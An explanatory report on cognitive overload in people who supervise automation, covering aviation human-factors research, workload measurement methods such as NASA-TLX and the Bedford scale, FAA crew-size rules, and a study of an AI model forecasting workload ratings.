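# Cognitive overload in people who supervise automation: aviation's standards and studies, and their use for AI systems

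## Mental workload and the job of watching automation

Cognitive overload occurs when a person's work demands more attention and mental processing than they can give, so they delay tasks, drop them or do them badly. People who supervise automation are particularly at risk, including airline pilots, air traffic controllers, power-station operators and, more recently, people who oversee AI systems. Their work can change within a minute from quiet watching to several urgent jobs at once. Aviation psychologists have studied the problem since the 1940s, and aviation authorities have written rules on crew size, cockpit design, alerts, training and rest.

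An ordinary airline flight shows both extremes. In cruise, the autopilot holds the aircraft's height and heading, and a computer called the flight management system steers it along the route the crew entered. The pilot flying controls the flight path, mostly by adjusting the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring watches and cross-checks. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman remarked that most flight activity is routine and that, although newer airliners had cut the crew from three to two, one person would be enough most of the time.

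Twenty minutes before landing, the air traffic controller assigns a different runway. The pilot monitoring acknowledges by radio, enters the new approach into the flight management system and finds the matching chart. The pilot flying has to check those entries and go through the new plan aloud. The aircraft keeps descending throughout, and the crew still have to slow it, extend the flaps and run the landing checklist. If a hydraulic pump fails now, they have another checklist to run. According to *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit automation, a crew facing such a late change must either reprogram the automation at a busy moment or fly without its most helpful functions.

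Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and processing capacity that a task takes up. It depends on the person as well as the task, and *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* includes both in its definition. The same runway change may be easy for a rested crew who know the airport but overload a tired crew who do not. Underload occurs when a task demands too little to hold the person's attention. Overload and underload lead to different kinds of mistakes. According to *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments on cognitive load*, a paper on control-room work, high load can narrow attention to one part of a problem and make it hard to adapt, while low load brings boredom, drowsiness and lapses. The crew in the example go from one condition to the other in a few minutes, and an average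 over their whole flight would hide both.

### Supervisory control and competing tasks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the concept of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed. He divided this work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A pilot does the first four in order by choosing a route, typing it in, watching the aircraft follow it, and disconnecting the autopilot when it turns the wrong way.

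Earl Wiener, a University of Miami researcher who studied airline crews for NASA, concluded in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new cockpits required less physical, observable work but made heavy demands on planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. A pilot who is sitting still may therefore be close to the limit of what they can handle, which is one reason researchers measure workload with rating scales as well as observation.

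Workload also depends on which tasks are combined, because some pairs interfere with each other far more than others. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explained this with multiple resource theory, which holds that a person has several partly separate pools of mental capacity. The pools differ by sense (seeing or hearing), by form of information (spatial or verbal), and by stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or responding by hand or voice). Two tasks interfere more when their combined demand is greater and when they draw on the same pools. A pilot can follow a radio message while watching the aircraft's position on a map, because the message is heard and verbal while the map is seen and spatial. Following the message while a colleague reads out a checklist is much harder, because both are heard and verbal. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review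 of work in which one person directs a group of robots, likewise reports that multitasking adds most to workload when the tasks are presented in similar ways or need similar mental resources.

In the runway change, the pilots must divide their visual attention among the flight management system, the chart and the view outside. A designer might present some of that information as sound, but on approach the pilots are already listening to the radio and each other. The separate pools are also not fully independent, so two hard tasks can still interfere when both need deliberate thought, even if their information arrives through different senses.

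### What happens to a person who watches

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, even with no competing task. This is called the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in research for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could search a screen before their performance dropped. *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance* (1950) describes the work. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to report rare, irregular jumps of double length. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it, and did not recover over the rest of the watch. A fresh observer could see the jumps easily, so eyesight does not explain the decline. Unlike pilots, though, the volunteers had nothing else to do and could not act on what they saw beyond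 reporting it.

Automation complacency, by contrast, means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. It grows with the system's good record, not simply with the hours on watch. Wiener took up the idea in a 1981 conference paper, "Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?" The term is open to question because it suggests a fault of character, when a busy person who looks less often at an instrument that never fails may be using scarce attention sensibly. Experimenters have since had to work out how to distinguish sensible checking from neglect.

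In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for a related failing, in which a person accepts an automated system's output over other evidence or misses a problem because the system did not report it. A pilot makes the first kind of error by following a computed descent path even though the chart shows higher ground, and the second by overlooking a fuel leak because no warning came on. Raja Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), attributed both poor monitoring and biased decisions to over-reliance, which they called misuse. They contrasted this with disuse, in which people neglect automation, commonly because of frequent false alarms. Adding warnings to prevent missed faults can therefore lead to disuse if it also produces more false alarms.

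Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who specialises in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), set out these three levels in a 1995 theory. A pilot might read the altitude correctly but not realise that it is too high for a newly assigned runway, and so not foresee a rushed landing. Automation can weaken all three levels, because the aircraft may change what it is doing without a new instruction from the crew. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions that pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?"

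The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a process take over more slowly and perform worse than people who have been running it. Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote a paper about it in 1995. Someone who has lost situation awareness while monitoring has to work out the state of the system and control it at the same time, which adds to their workload when they are already busy.

### Bainbridge's argument

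Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had by then explained why these difficulties are inherent in the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove that person from the system. The designer makes errors too, and these cause problems in operation. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

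Taking over requires skill with the controls, and physical skill decays without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to make repeated corrections, which adds to the load. Something is probably wrong with the process at takeover, so it may need unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the person stepping in should be more skilled and less loaded than average. However, long periods of monitoring reduce the operator's skill, and an emergency adds to their workload.

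Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice gives them little that they can use under pressure. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

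An operator also needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they formed predictions and decisions ready for use, which a list of instrument readings would not have replaced. Someone who must take over at once from an automatic controller has no time to prepare this way and has to act on minimal information.

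Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Her claim is stronger than Mackworth's results, which show more misses but not a complete failure to detect. The weaker claim is still enough to support her next point, that if people miss rare faults, an automatic alarm has to catch them, and someone then has to notice when the alarm itself fails. She added that making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

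Bainbridge described a more serious irony, which concerns competence. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, taking more factors into account and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training, contrary to the usual hope of saving on staff.

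Her argument applies where a person has to step in to save the process, and she identified cases where that is unnecessary or impossible. If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, the automation can stop it. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response will work, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. An aircraft in flight falls between these cases. The crew cannot shut it down, and they often have some time to act, though perhaps less than they need to work out what is happening.

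### Wiener's observation

Bainbridge remarked that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Wiener found a version of this in airline cockpits. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he gathered the opinions and experiences, over three years, of crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early airliner with computer screens in place of many dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high.

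The flight management system, for example, saves effort as long as the plan holds, which is mostly in cruise, when the crew have effort to spare. When the plan changes, the crew have to do extra typing and checking. Plans change most often near the airport, where the pilots are also talking to controllers and looking out for other traffic. Woods and Sarter treated this as a case of what they called the escalation principle, that people need to monitor, communicate and think more as a situation becomes more unusual, faster or more critical. Any work that the computer itself creates tends to come at the same time.

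Wiener relied largely on what pilots told him about one type of aircraft, so his evidence is better at showing that the pattern exists than at measuring its size. Pilots also disagreed about the remedy. In a University of Texas survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 countries, cited in *User Centered Design (VII)*, the share who would avoid reprogramming the computer under high workload ranged from 35% to 64% by country. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, reprints a list of claims that John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, found in the literature of the period. The list includes the claims that cockpit automation "increases, decreases and redistributes workload". On Wiener's account, all three can be true at different times in a single flight.

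### Regulation and guidance

Two authorities write most of the aviation requirements relevant to this report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the European Union and drafts its aviation rules, which the European Commission adopts as binding law.

Regulations are compulsory, and guidance describes how to comply with them. A manufacturer that cannot show compliance with a regulation does not get its design approved, and an airline that breaks an operating rule can lose its permission to fly. The FAA publishes much of its guidance in advisory circulars, which set out accepted ways to meet regulations but are not binding. EASA's nearest equivalent is its "acceptable means of compliance". A company may use another method if it persuades the authority that the method meets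 the rule, so guidance has some force in practice even though it is not binding.

The distinction matters for workload because the binding text is often broad. The American rule on minimum flight crew requires enough people for safe operation, considering each person's workload, but sets no numerical limit. Evaluators have to judge whether a particular cockpit meets it. In *Human Factors for Flight Deck Certification Personnel*, Cardosi and Huntley (1993) reported that a survey of handbooks, advisory circulars and courses had found little usable material on human performance to help them. FAA test pilots had been able to judge older cockpits from their own experience with knobs and dials, but automated cockpits went well beyond that experience. The FAA's research programme paid for week-long seminars for about 120 certification staff, with Wickens among the contributors, and the resulting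 textbook covers multiple resources, underload and ways to predict and assess workload.

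## Predicting and measuring workload

A designer can estimate the workload of a late runway change before any crew has flown one in a new cockpit. The simplest way is time-line analysis, which divides the time the tasks require by the time available for them. Suppose the pilot monitoring needs 6 seconds to acknowledge the controller, 20 to enter the new approach, 10 to find the chart and 6 to go over the entries with the pilot flying. These tasks take 42 seconds in total, so if 60 seconds are available, the workload is 42 ÷ 60, or 70%.

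The result depends heavily on the time window the analyst chooses. If the controller calls 15 seconds later, the same work fills 93% of the remaining 45 seconds. If the crew must finish the radio call and the data entry in the first 20 seconds, those 26 seconds of work take up 130% of the available time, although the figure for the whole minute is still 70%. A result above 100% means the pilot will finish late, skip something or do two things at once. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), guidance on the crews of large aircraft, describes time-line analysis as acceptable but warns that it has no value unless the analyst gets the available time right. It adds that there is no absolute standard for interpreting the percentages. They are more useful for finding the busy moments in a flight and for comparing a new cockpit with one already in service.

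Time-line analysis also treats a person as doing one thing at a time. Pilots often type while they listen, so adding the two durations overstates the time they need, and it doesn't show whether they can do both well. In the 1980s, during planning for a new helicopter, researchers working for the US Army developed a method that deals with this overlap, called VACP (visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor). An analyst breaks the job into small tasks and scores each one from 0 to 7 for the demand it makes on seeing, hearing, thinking and moving. Where tasks overlap, the analyst adds their scores separately for each of the four kinds of demand.

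In an invented example, typing an entry scores 4 for seeing, 0 for hearing, 3 for thinking and 7 for moving, while following a radio message scores 0, 5, 5 and 0. A pilot who does both has totals of 4, 5, 8 and 7, so only thinking exceeds the top of the scale. If the pilot instead types while reading a chart, which scores 6, 0, 5 and 1, the totals are 10, 0, 8 and 8. A designer can see that the second combination is worse, mainly because of its visual demand. However, the scores rest on expert judgement, and two tasks scored 3 may not add up to the same demand as one scored 6. The totals also leave out conflicts between different kinds of demand, which some later models add as a penalty.

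Both methods work better for actions that an observer can see than for silent monitoring. The FAA recommends time-line analysis for actions such as control movements and data entry, whose start and finish an analyst can time. In the runway example, 18 seconds of the minute are left over. The load is 70% if the analyst counts them as free, and 100% if the analyst assumes that the pilot spends them watching the descent. An analyst using VACP can give monitoring a high visual score, but still has to guess how often the pilot looks, for how long, and how much thought each look takes. For a supervisor whose job is mostly watching, those guesses determine nearly the whole result.

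### The NASA Task Load Index

Once people can try the task, evaluators can ask them how demanding it was. The most common questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988) defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By that definition, two people who do a task equally well can have different workloads, which only they can report.

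The questionnaire has six scales:

- Mental demand is the amount of thinking, deciding, remembering and searching.
- Physical demand is the amount of pushing, pulling, turning and other bodily activity.
- Temporal demand is the time pressure that the person felt.
- Performance is how successful the person thinks they were. A low number means good performance, which often confuses people when they answer aloud.
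- Effort is how hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did.
- Frustration is how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt, as opposed to secure and content.

The person marks each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The evaluator then shows them all 15 possible pairs of scales to find out which scales matter most for this task. For each pair, the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. In NASA's manual for the computer version, the last step is to multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by 15.

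A pilot monitoring who has just dealt with a late runway change might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight (0–5) | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 355 | 15 | 1,105 |

The weighted score is 1,105 ÷ 15, or 73.7. The unweighted average of the six ratings is 355 ÷ 6, or 59.2. The weighted score is higher because this pilot gave the most weight to mental demand and time pressure, which also had the highest ratings. A heavily weighted source of load can still have a low rating, because the weights identify where the load comes from and the ratings measure how much of it there is. In one of Hart and Staveland's experiments, people named physical demand as the main source of load in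 a difficult steering task but rated it at only 26.

Many researchers leave out the weights, partly to save time (*Investigating the Task Load*, 2025). Hart and Staveland found that the ratings took less than a minute and the weights up to two minutes. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies that had used or discussed the questionnaire. Researchers in 29 of those studies compared weighted and unweighted scores, and variously found the unweighted version more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive. Leaving out the weights is therefore defensible, but a 59 from one study and a 74 from another may come from identical ratings if only one of the studies used weights.

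The evidence for the questionnaire's soundness is uneven. Hart and Staveland tested the final version on six men, who did 13 kinds of laboratory task. The six scales together accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in a separate rating of overall workload. The same men gave both sets of ratings, so this close fit mainly shows that their answers were consistent. In a separate study, people who rated the same tasks four weeks apart gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.83. They also scored tasks about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, although the pattern across tasks was the same. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists several steps missing from the original 1986 documentation, including a test of whether the six scales measure separate things. In Hart and Staveland's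 data the scales overlapped considerably, with a correlation of 0.76 between ratings of mental demand and effort. Hart thought the overlap was to be expected if all six measure aspects of one thing.

A single rating of overall workload might do nearly as well as NASA-TLX's six scales. In 1992, Hill and colleagues compared four rating methods on three US Army systems and found that these two were the most sensitive and the most acceptable to operators. The six scales still help a designer decide what to change, because time pressure and frustration call for different remedies.

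The questionnaire does not interrupt the task because people fill it in afterwards, but they then have to remember the task and sum it up. A pilot who had one very demanding minute in an otherwise quiet twenty-one may give a moderate rating. NASA's manual suggests rating each segment separately, or playing back a video and stopping it for ratings. In simulations of helicopter flight and supervisory control, ratings made during a replay agreed closely with ratings made at the time.

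### Spare capacity and ratings during the task

People use the Bedford scale, which British test pilots and researchers developed at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, to rate how much capacity they had to spare during a task. They first answer questions about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. Their answers narrow the 10-point scale to a group of ratings, and they pick the one whose description fits best. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean that the workload was satisfactory, 4 to 6 that it was tolerable but too high for comfort, 7 to 9 that the person could finish the task but the workload was not tolerable, and 10 that they abandoned the task.

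The Bedford scale's question about spare capacity suits supervisory work, where the operator needs spare capacity to handle a fault. But a pilot who had no second problem to deal with can only guess how well they would have handled one, and the scale's single rating does not show what caused the load. NASA's *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* (2023), a brief for spacecraft designers, therefore recommends NASA-TLX while a design can still change and the Bedford scale for checking the finished version.

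Air traffic comes in waves, so air traffic control researchers often need to know how workload changes over an hour. Researchers in Britain developed instantaneous self-assessment to measure this. A light or sound prompts the controller at regular intervals, commonly every two minutes, to press one of five buttons, ranging from underused to overloaded. The responses show peaks and quiet periods that a questionnaire at the end would average out.

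Rehmann, Stein and Rosenberg tried a similar method with pilots in 1983, as the FAA's *Minimum Flight Crew* (2005) reports in its guidance for small aircraft. A tone sounded once a minute in a flight simulator, and the pilot rated their workload from 1 to 10 on a keypad. These ratings followed the difficulty of the flight more accurately than ratings given afterwards. Pilots also took longer to answer when they rated their workload as high, so the delay was also a measure of workload.

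The delay also suggests the method's main fault, that answering is one more task. Tattersall and Foord found in 1996 that people got worse at a tracking task when they had to give instantaneous ratings. An overloaded controller may also ignore the prompt, leaving no rating for the moment of greatest interest. An evaluator should count a missed prompt as a possible sign of overload instead of discarding it.

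### Secondary tasks

Asking someone to do a second task tests their spare capacity directly. A pilot might have to respond to occasional tones or estimate when ten seconds have passed, while giving priority to flying. If the pilot's answers get slower or less accurate during the approach, the approach is probably taking up capacity that was free in cruise.

The choice of second task matters because, in Wickens's theory, people have separate pools of capacity, so a pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond easily to a tone by voice. A survey by Ogden and colleagues in 1979 identified 12 classes of secondary task and found no single best one. In a simulator study that the FAA summarises, Casali and Wierwille made the pilots' radio tasks harder but kept the flying the same. Time estimation and direct measures of how well the pilots handled the radio were sensitive to the change,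 but measures of aircraft control were not.

The second task can also add to the load it is supposed to measure, or the person may attend to it at the expense of the first. That makes the method safer in a simulator than in a real aircraft. Using a task that is already part of the job can reduce the problem. For example, researchers can measure how long a pilot takes to answer routine radio calls.

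### Heart, eye and brain measures

Bodily signals do not require the operator to stop and answer anything, and they can show changes from second to second. Each of them also responds to things other than mental work:

- Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, and the intervals between beats tend to become more even. Physical effort, fear, heat and caffeine affect the heart too.
- Pupils widen when a task becomes harder, and people often blink less when they have a lot to look at. Changes in light have a much larger effect on the pupil, which is a problem in a cockpit that flies in and out of cloud.
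- Electrodes on the scalp pick up rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, some of which strengthen or weaken with mental effort. Movements of the eyes, jaw and head produce signals that researchers have to remove.

Casali and Wierwille found that pupil size followed the difficulty of the radio work in their simulator, where they could control the lighting. In 1998 Hankins and Wilson recorded heart, eye and brain activity in real flights, along with the pilots' own ratings, and concluded that each measure gave different information. No single measure can therefore stand in for workload as a whole, which is a reason to use several. Hicks and Wierwille had earlier compared five methods in a driving simulator and found ratings and driving performance more sensitive than irregularity of the heartbeat.

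Researchers have not agreed on which signal is most reliable. Matthews and colleagues have suggested that workload ratings reflect how people perceive themselves, and that these perceptions are only loosely related to brain activity. If so, a brain recording and a questionnaire can disagree without either being faulty. Sensors also take time to fit and adjust. Because people's normal values differ widely, researchers have to record each person at rest or on an easy task before they can interpret a change.

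### When ratings and performance disagree

Performance can stay the same while workload rises, because people try harder. Pilots might fly equally accurate approaches in two cockpits but end up close to exhaustion in one of them. A designer who recorded only the flight path would not know that the pilots in that cockpit had no spare capacity to handle a hydraulic failure.

Performance can also get worse without much change in the workload ratings. Hart and Staveland pointed out that people can keep their workload down by dropping tasks, accepting a lower standard or refusing to try any harder. A helicopter pilot may hold the aircraft almost still when hovering is the only task, let it drift by a few feet when also aiming at a target, and report the same workload both times. An evaluator who does not measure the drift will miss the extra demand of aiming.

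Monitoring produces a third kind of mismatch. Watching for rare signals looks easy, but people can rate it as very demanding. Hart cited work by Warm, Dember and Hancock on this point and attributed the high ratings to boredom. A low rating can also be misleading, because a drowsy operator may not realize they missed a signal and may rate a watch that went badly as comfortable.

Hart and Staveland noted that operators who consider a task's workload excessive may start shedding work or rushing their answers, even when the task's objective demands are low. A supervisor's high workload rating therefore deserves attention even if time-line analysis doesn't show a high workload.

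### The search for an overload limit

NASA-TLX has no agreed redline, or score above which work is unsafe, though managers would find one convenient. Hart and Staveland explained that workload has no physical unit, no clear zero and no clear upper limit. People judge a task against others that come to mind, so a pilot may rate the same landing approach lower after an emergency drill than after a quiet cruise. Weighting the ratings and using a computer instead of paper also affect scores, which makes a redline harder to set. Hart found few studies that had proposed one, including a study by Hoffman and colleagues (2003) of a new instruction to flight crews about spacing between aircraft. Hart thought that a limit valid across different tasks was still a long way off.

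Researchers have proposed an overload threshold for another questionnaire, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique. People rate time pressure, mental effort and psychological stress as low, medium or high, and a calculation turns the answers into a score of up to 100. In 1988 Reid and Colle looked for the score at which performance began to suffer, and suggested about 40. They later reported a similar figure from a simulated ground-attack mission, which suggests that a limit found in the laboratory can carry over to a realistic task. The limit is harder to apply to individuals because their scores vary so much. Hart and Staveland cited several experiments in which the standard deviation of these scores was more than half the average. With that much spread, some people will score well above 40 on a task that the average person rates as easy.

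Evaluators can also compare a workload score with past scores. Rebecca Grier gathered NASA-TLX scores from more than 200 publications in 2015 and found that half were below about 50 and three quarters below about 60. By that comparison, a score of 65 is unusually high but not necessarily too high, because her collection includes demanding tasks that people did well and easy ones that they did badly.

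NASA limits spacecraft workload to a Bedford rating of no more than 3 for normal tasks and no more than 6 for others. The scale describes workload as satisfactory up to 3, tolerable from 4 to 6 and intolerable above that, so an engineer can explain what the limits mean. They are design requirements, and a crew that rates a task 7 will not necessarily fail at it. For small aircraft, the FAA advises deciding which Bedford rating is unacceptable before testing begins, which stops a manufacturer from picking a convenient one after seeing the results. The FAA still leaves the final decision to the test team's judgement.

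An organisation can establish its own limit in a similar way. It can make a simulated task harder in steps, note when its operators start to miss calls or skip checks, and record the ratings they give at that point. This limit would apply to those operators, that task and that version of the questionnaire. Researchers have also proposed limits on utilisation, the fraction of time an operator is busy, mainly for people who supervise several machines.

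### ISO 10075

The international standard on mental workload, ISO 10075, does not set a limit either. Its three parts cover terms and concepts, principles for designing work, and requirements for measurement methods. It uses "mental stress" for the outside influences on a person's mind and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on that person. "Stress" in this sense is neutral and includes ordinary job demands. A late runway change puts the same stress on every crew, but probably more strain on a tired one.

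The distinction between stress and strain helps clarify what each method can show. Time-line analysis and VACP describe the stress, because they don't account for who is doing the work, while ratings and bodily signals describe the strain. The standard also covers the effects of too little demand, with separate terms for fatigue, monotony, reduced vigilance and the irritable reluctance that comes from repetitive work. Someone assessing a monitoring job should look for all of these, because a shorter task list might relieve fatigue but make monotony worse.

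The part on measurement says that a rough survey and a research study need different levels of precision. It asks the developers of a method for evidence of its reliability, validity and sensitivity, among other qualities. A company that makes up its own five-question survey has no such evidence, even if the questions look sensible.

### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

People can only answer a workload questionnaire after they have done the task. One alternative is to ask experts to predict the answers. In 1991, Vidulich, Ward and Schueren had two groups forecast the workload of six cockpit display formats, then compared the forecasts with ratings from people who had used the displays in a simulator. They concluded that the forecasts were useful if a group of experts was available.

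Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, replaced the experts with an AI model. Each of their 162 participants did one of three kinds of computer task: writing an email from information in an attachment, buying items on a mock shopping website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did their task in a basic version, a more complex version and a badly presented version. On the badly presented website, for instance, item names appeared only when the user pointed at a picture. After each version, participants filled in NASA-TLX without the weights.

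The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast the scores, using four sets of instructions. In some, the model only read the task materials, and in others it did the task itself, clicking through the website or talking to the chatbot. The forecasts were closest to the human ratings when the researchers had the model do the task and imagine itself as a person. The table compares those forecasts with the average human scores. Each score is the total of the six scales and can range from 0 to 600.

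| Task | Rated by | Basic | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 287.9 | 317.6 | 308.4 |
| Email | Simulated users | 57.2 | 92.2 | 111.5 |
| Website | People | 121.7 | 158.4 | 200.7 |
| Website | Simulated users | 118.8 | 184.7 | 150.3 |
| Chatbot | People | 276.5 | 344.9 | 314.4 |
| Chatbot | Simulated users | 102.2 | 137.9 | 133.2 |

The simulated users rated both altered versions as harder than the basic one in all three tasks. They greatly underestimated the workload of the email and chatbot tasks, giving the basic email task about a fifth of the human score. On the website task, people found bad presentation much harder than added complexity, but the model predicted the reverse. Its written explanations did not mention the hidden item names, which may partly explain the error. The model also reversed the order for email, although the difference between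 the two human scores was not statistically reliable. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same reversal when Kuo and colleagues repeated the email test with them.

With the best set of instructions, the model's forecasts had a correlation of up to 0.83 with the human ratings, but the table shows weaker agreement than that figure suggests. Each correlation covered all six scales at once, so the model could raise it just by rating mental demand above physical demand, as would be expected for computer tasks. A simple correction brought the forecasts closer to the human scores, but the researchers derived it from the same scores they used to check it, so a new task might need a different correction.

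The simulated users also varied much less than people. On the basic email task, the standard error of the average was 19.1 points for the 54 people and 1.4 for the same number of simulated users, which implies that individual human scores were more than ten times as spread out. The forecasts therefore barely represent the people who struggle most, whom designers need to consider to prevent overload. None of the tasks involved long periods of watching. Kuo and colleagues recommend the method for comparing a design with an earlier version, but advise caution when using it to choose between two different changes. They do not propose it as a replacement for tests with people.

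### Choosing a combination of measures

The FAA recommends using objective and subjective measures together, and their disagreements are a good reason to do so. The best combination depends on the stage of the design and the decision the evaluator has to make.

While the design exists only on paper, time-line analysis can find the busiest minutes and VACP can show which tasks conflict within them. The analyst should run the time-line twice, once counting monitoring as free time and once as work. If the design looks acceptable only when monitoring counts as free time, it needs early testing with people.

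In a simulator, a reasonable minimum is a record of performance, NASA-TLX after each segment, and an observer who knows the job. The record should include minor duties such as routine radio calls, because people tend to drop those first. The observer can look for the behaviours that the FAA lists as suggesting high workload: one-word replies, incorrect repetition of a controller's instructions, skipped checklist items, fixation on one display, and long delays over decisions. These behaviours don't prove overload, but they help identify moments to examine more closely.

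Ratings every minute or two locate a brief peak in workload better than a questionnaire at the end. If interrupting the work might be dangerous, people can give the ratings while watching a video replay instead. A secondary task is useful when everyone performs well and the evaluator wants to know how much spare capacity they have. Heart, eye and brain recordings make sense when the evaluator has the equipment, can control light and movement, and has recorded each person's normal values, but they are a poor choice as the only measure.

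A test of a job that is mostly monitoring has to last as long as a real watch and include rare faults the operator does not expect. The evaluator should record how many faults the operator notices and how long it takes to notice each one. Ratings can then show whether the watch was tiring or dull, which detection figures alone would not.

Comparisons are easier to interpret than single scores. The FAA prefers to have the same pilots do the same scripted tasks on the new system and a familiar one, with little time between the two. Half of them should start with the new system, so that practice and fatigue do not favour either. The familiar system needs a good safety record, since matching the workload of a bad design proves little. The pilots in the test should also resemble the eventual users. Company test pilots know the equipment unusually well, and a display that leaves them time to spare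 may overload an ordinary pilot who is tired.

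## Setting the size of the crew

When a workload test shows two pilots falling behind, the FAA expects the manufacturer to redesign the system or change the procedures rather than add a third pilot, because manufacturers usually set the crew size at the start of the design. The official evaluation then checks whether that crew is large enough.

The American rule on the minimum crew for large aircraft is section 25.1523 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lists three things to consider: the workload on each crew member, how easily they can reach and use the controls they need, and the kind of flying for which the manufacturer wants approval. Appendix D to Part 25 gives more detailed criteria, and its text dates from 1965.

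The appendix lists six basic workload functions: flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and command decisions. A late runway change can involve all six, including a command decision on whether to accept the new runway.

The FAA also considers ten workload factors. Three concern the equipment:

- how easy and simple the controls are to reach and operate
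- how noticeable the instruments and failure warnings are, and how far they direct the crew to the right action
- how far the aircraft can isolate a failure, or switch to a backup, without the crew's help

Four concern the work itself:

- the number, urgency and complexity of the procedures
- the degree and duration of concentrated mental and physical effort, in normal flight and when diagnosing faults
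- the amount of system monitoring needed en route
- the communications and navigation workload

The other three concern events that disrupt the normal division of work:

- actions that take a crew member away from their post
- emergencies that may lead to further emergencies
- the incapacitation of a crew member, where the operating rules require at least two pilots

This list includes monitoring as a demand on the crew, but it has no factor for having too little to do. That omission matters more on a long night flight over the ocean, when there is little to do, than during a runway change. The later guidance goes a little further, advising that each person's duties should keep them continuously involved and aware.

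### From the 1981 task force to a test procedure

Many earlier airliners carried a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and systems while two pilots flew. In early 1981, the US President set up a task force to advise whether two people could safely operate the new generation of jets, and whether certifying aircraft for a crew of two was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote flight safety. The task force reported on 2 July that year and recommended, among other things, that the FAA complete the section on minimum crew in its flight-test handbook and keep it current. The FAA agreed, then decided in late 1982 to turn the whole handbook into advisory circulars so that the public could formally obtain it. The circular on crew size, AC 25.1523-1, appeared in February 1993.

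The procedure starts early in development, when the manufacturer and the FAA discuss which features of the cockpit are likely to affect workload. The manufacturer assesses these on paper, for example with time-line analysis. A new model, or a change that removes a crew member from an existing model, needs a fuller evaluation than adding a single instrument.

Evaluators usually decide whether to accept a design by comparing it with a cockpit that has proved itself in service. They also review the older cockpit's record so that the new one does not repeat its problems. If the new design greatly changes the level of automation or the pilots' duties, the comparison is less useful, and the manufacturer may need to add realistic simulation or flight tests. The team also uses simulation or analysis before choosing which failures to test in flight, because it has to know how each failure would divide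 the work between the pilots.

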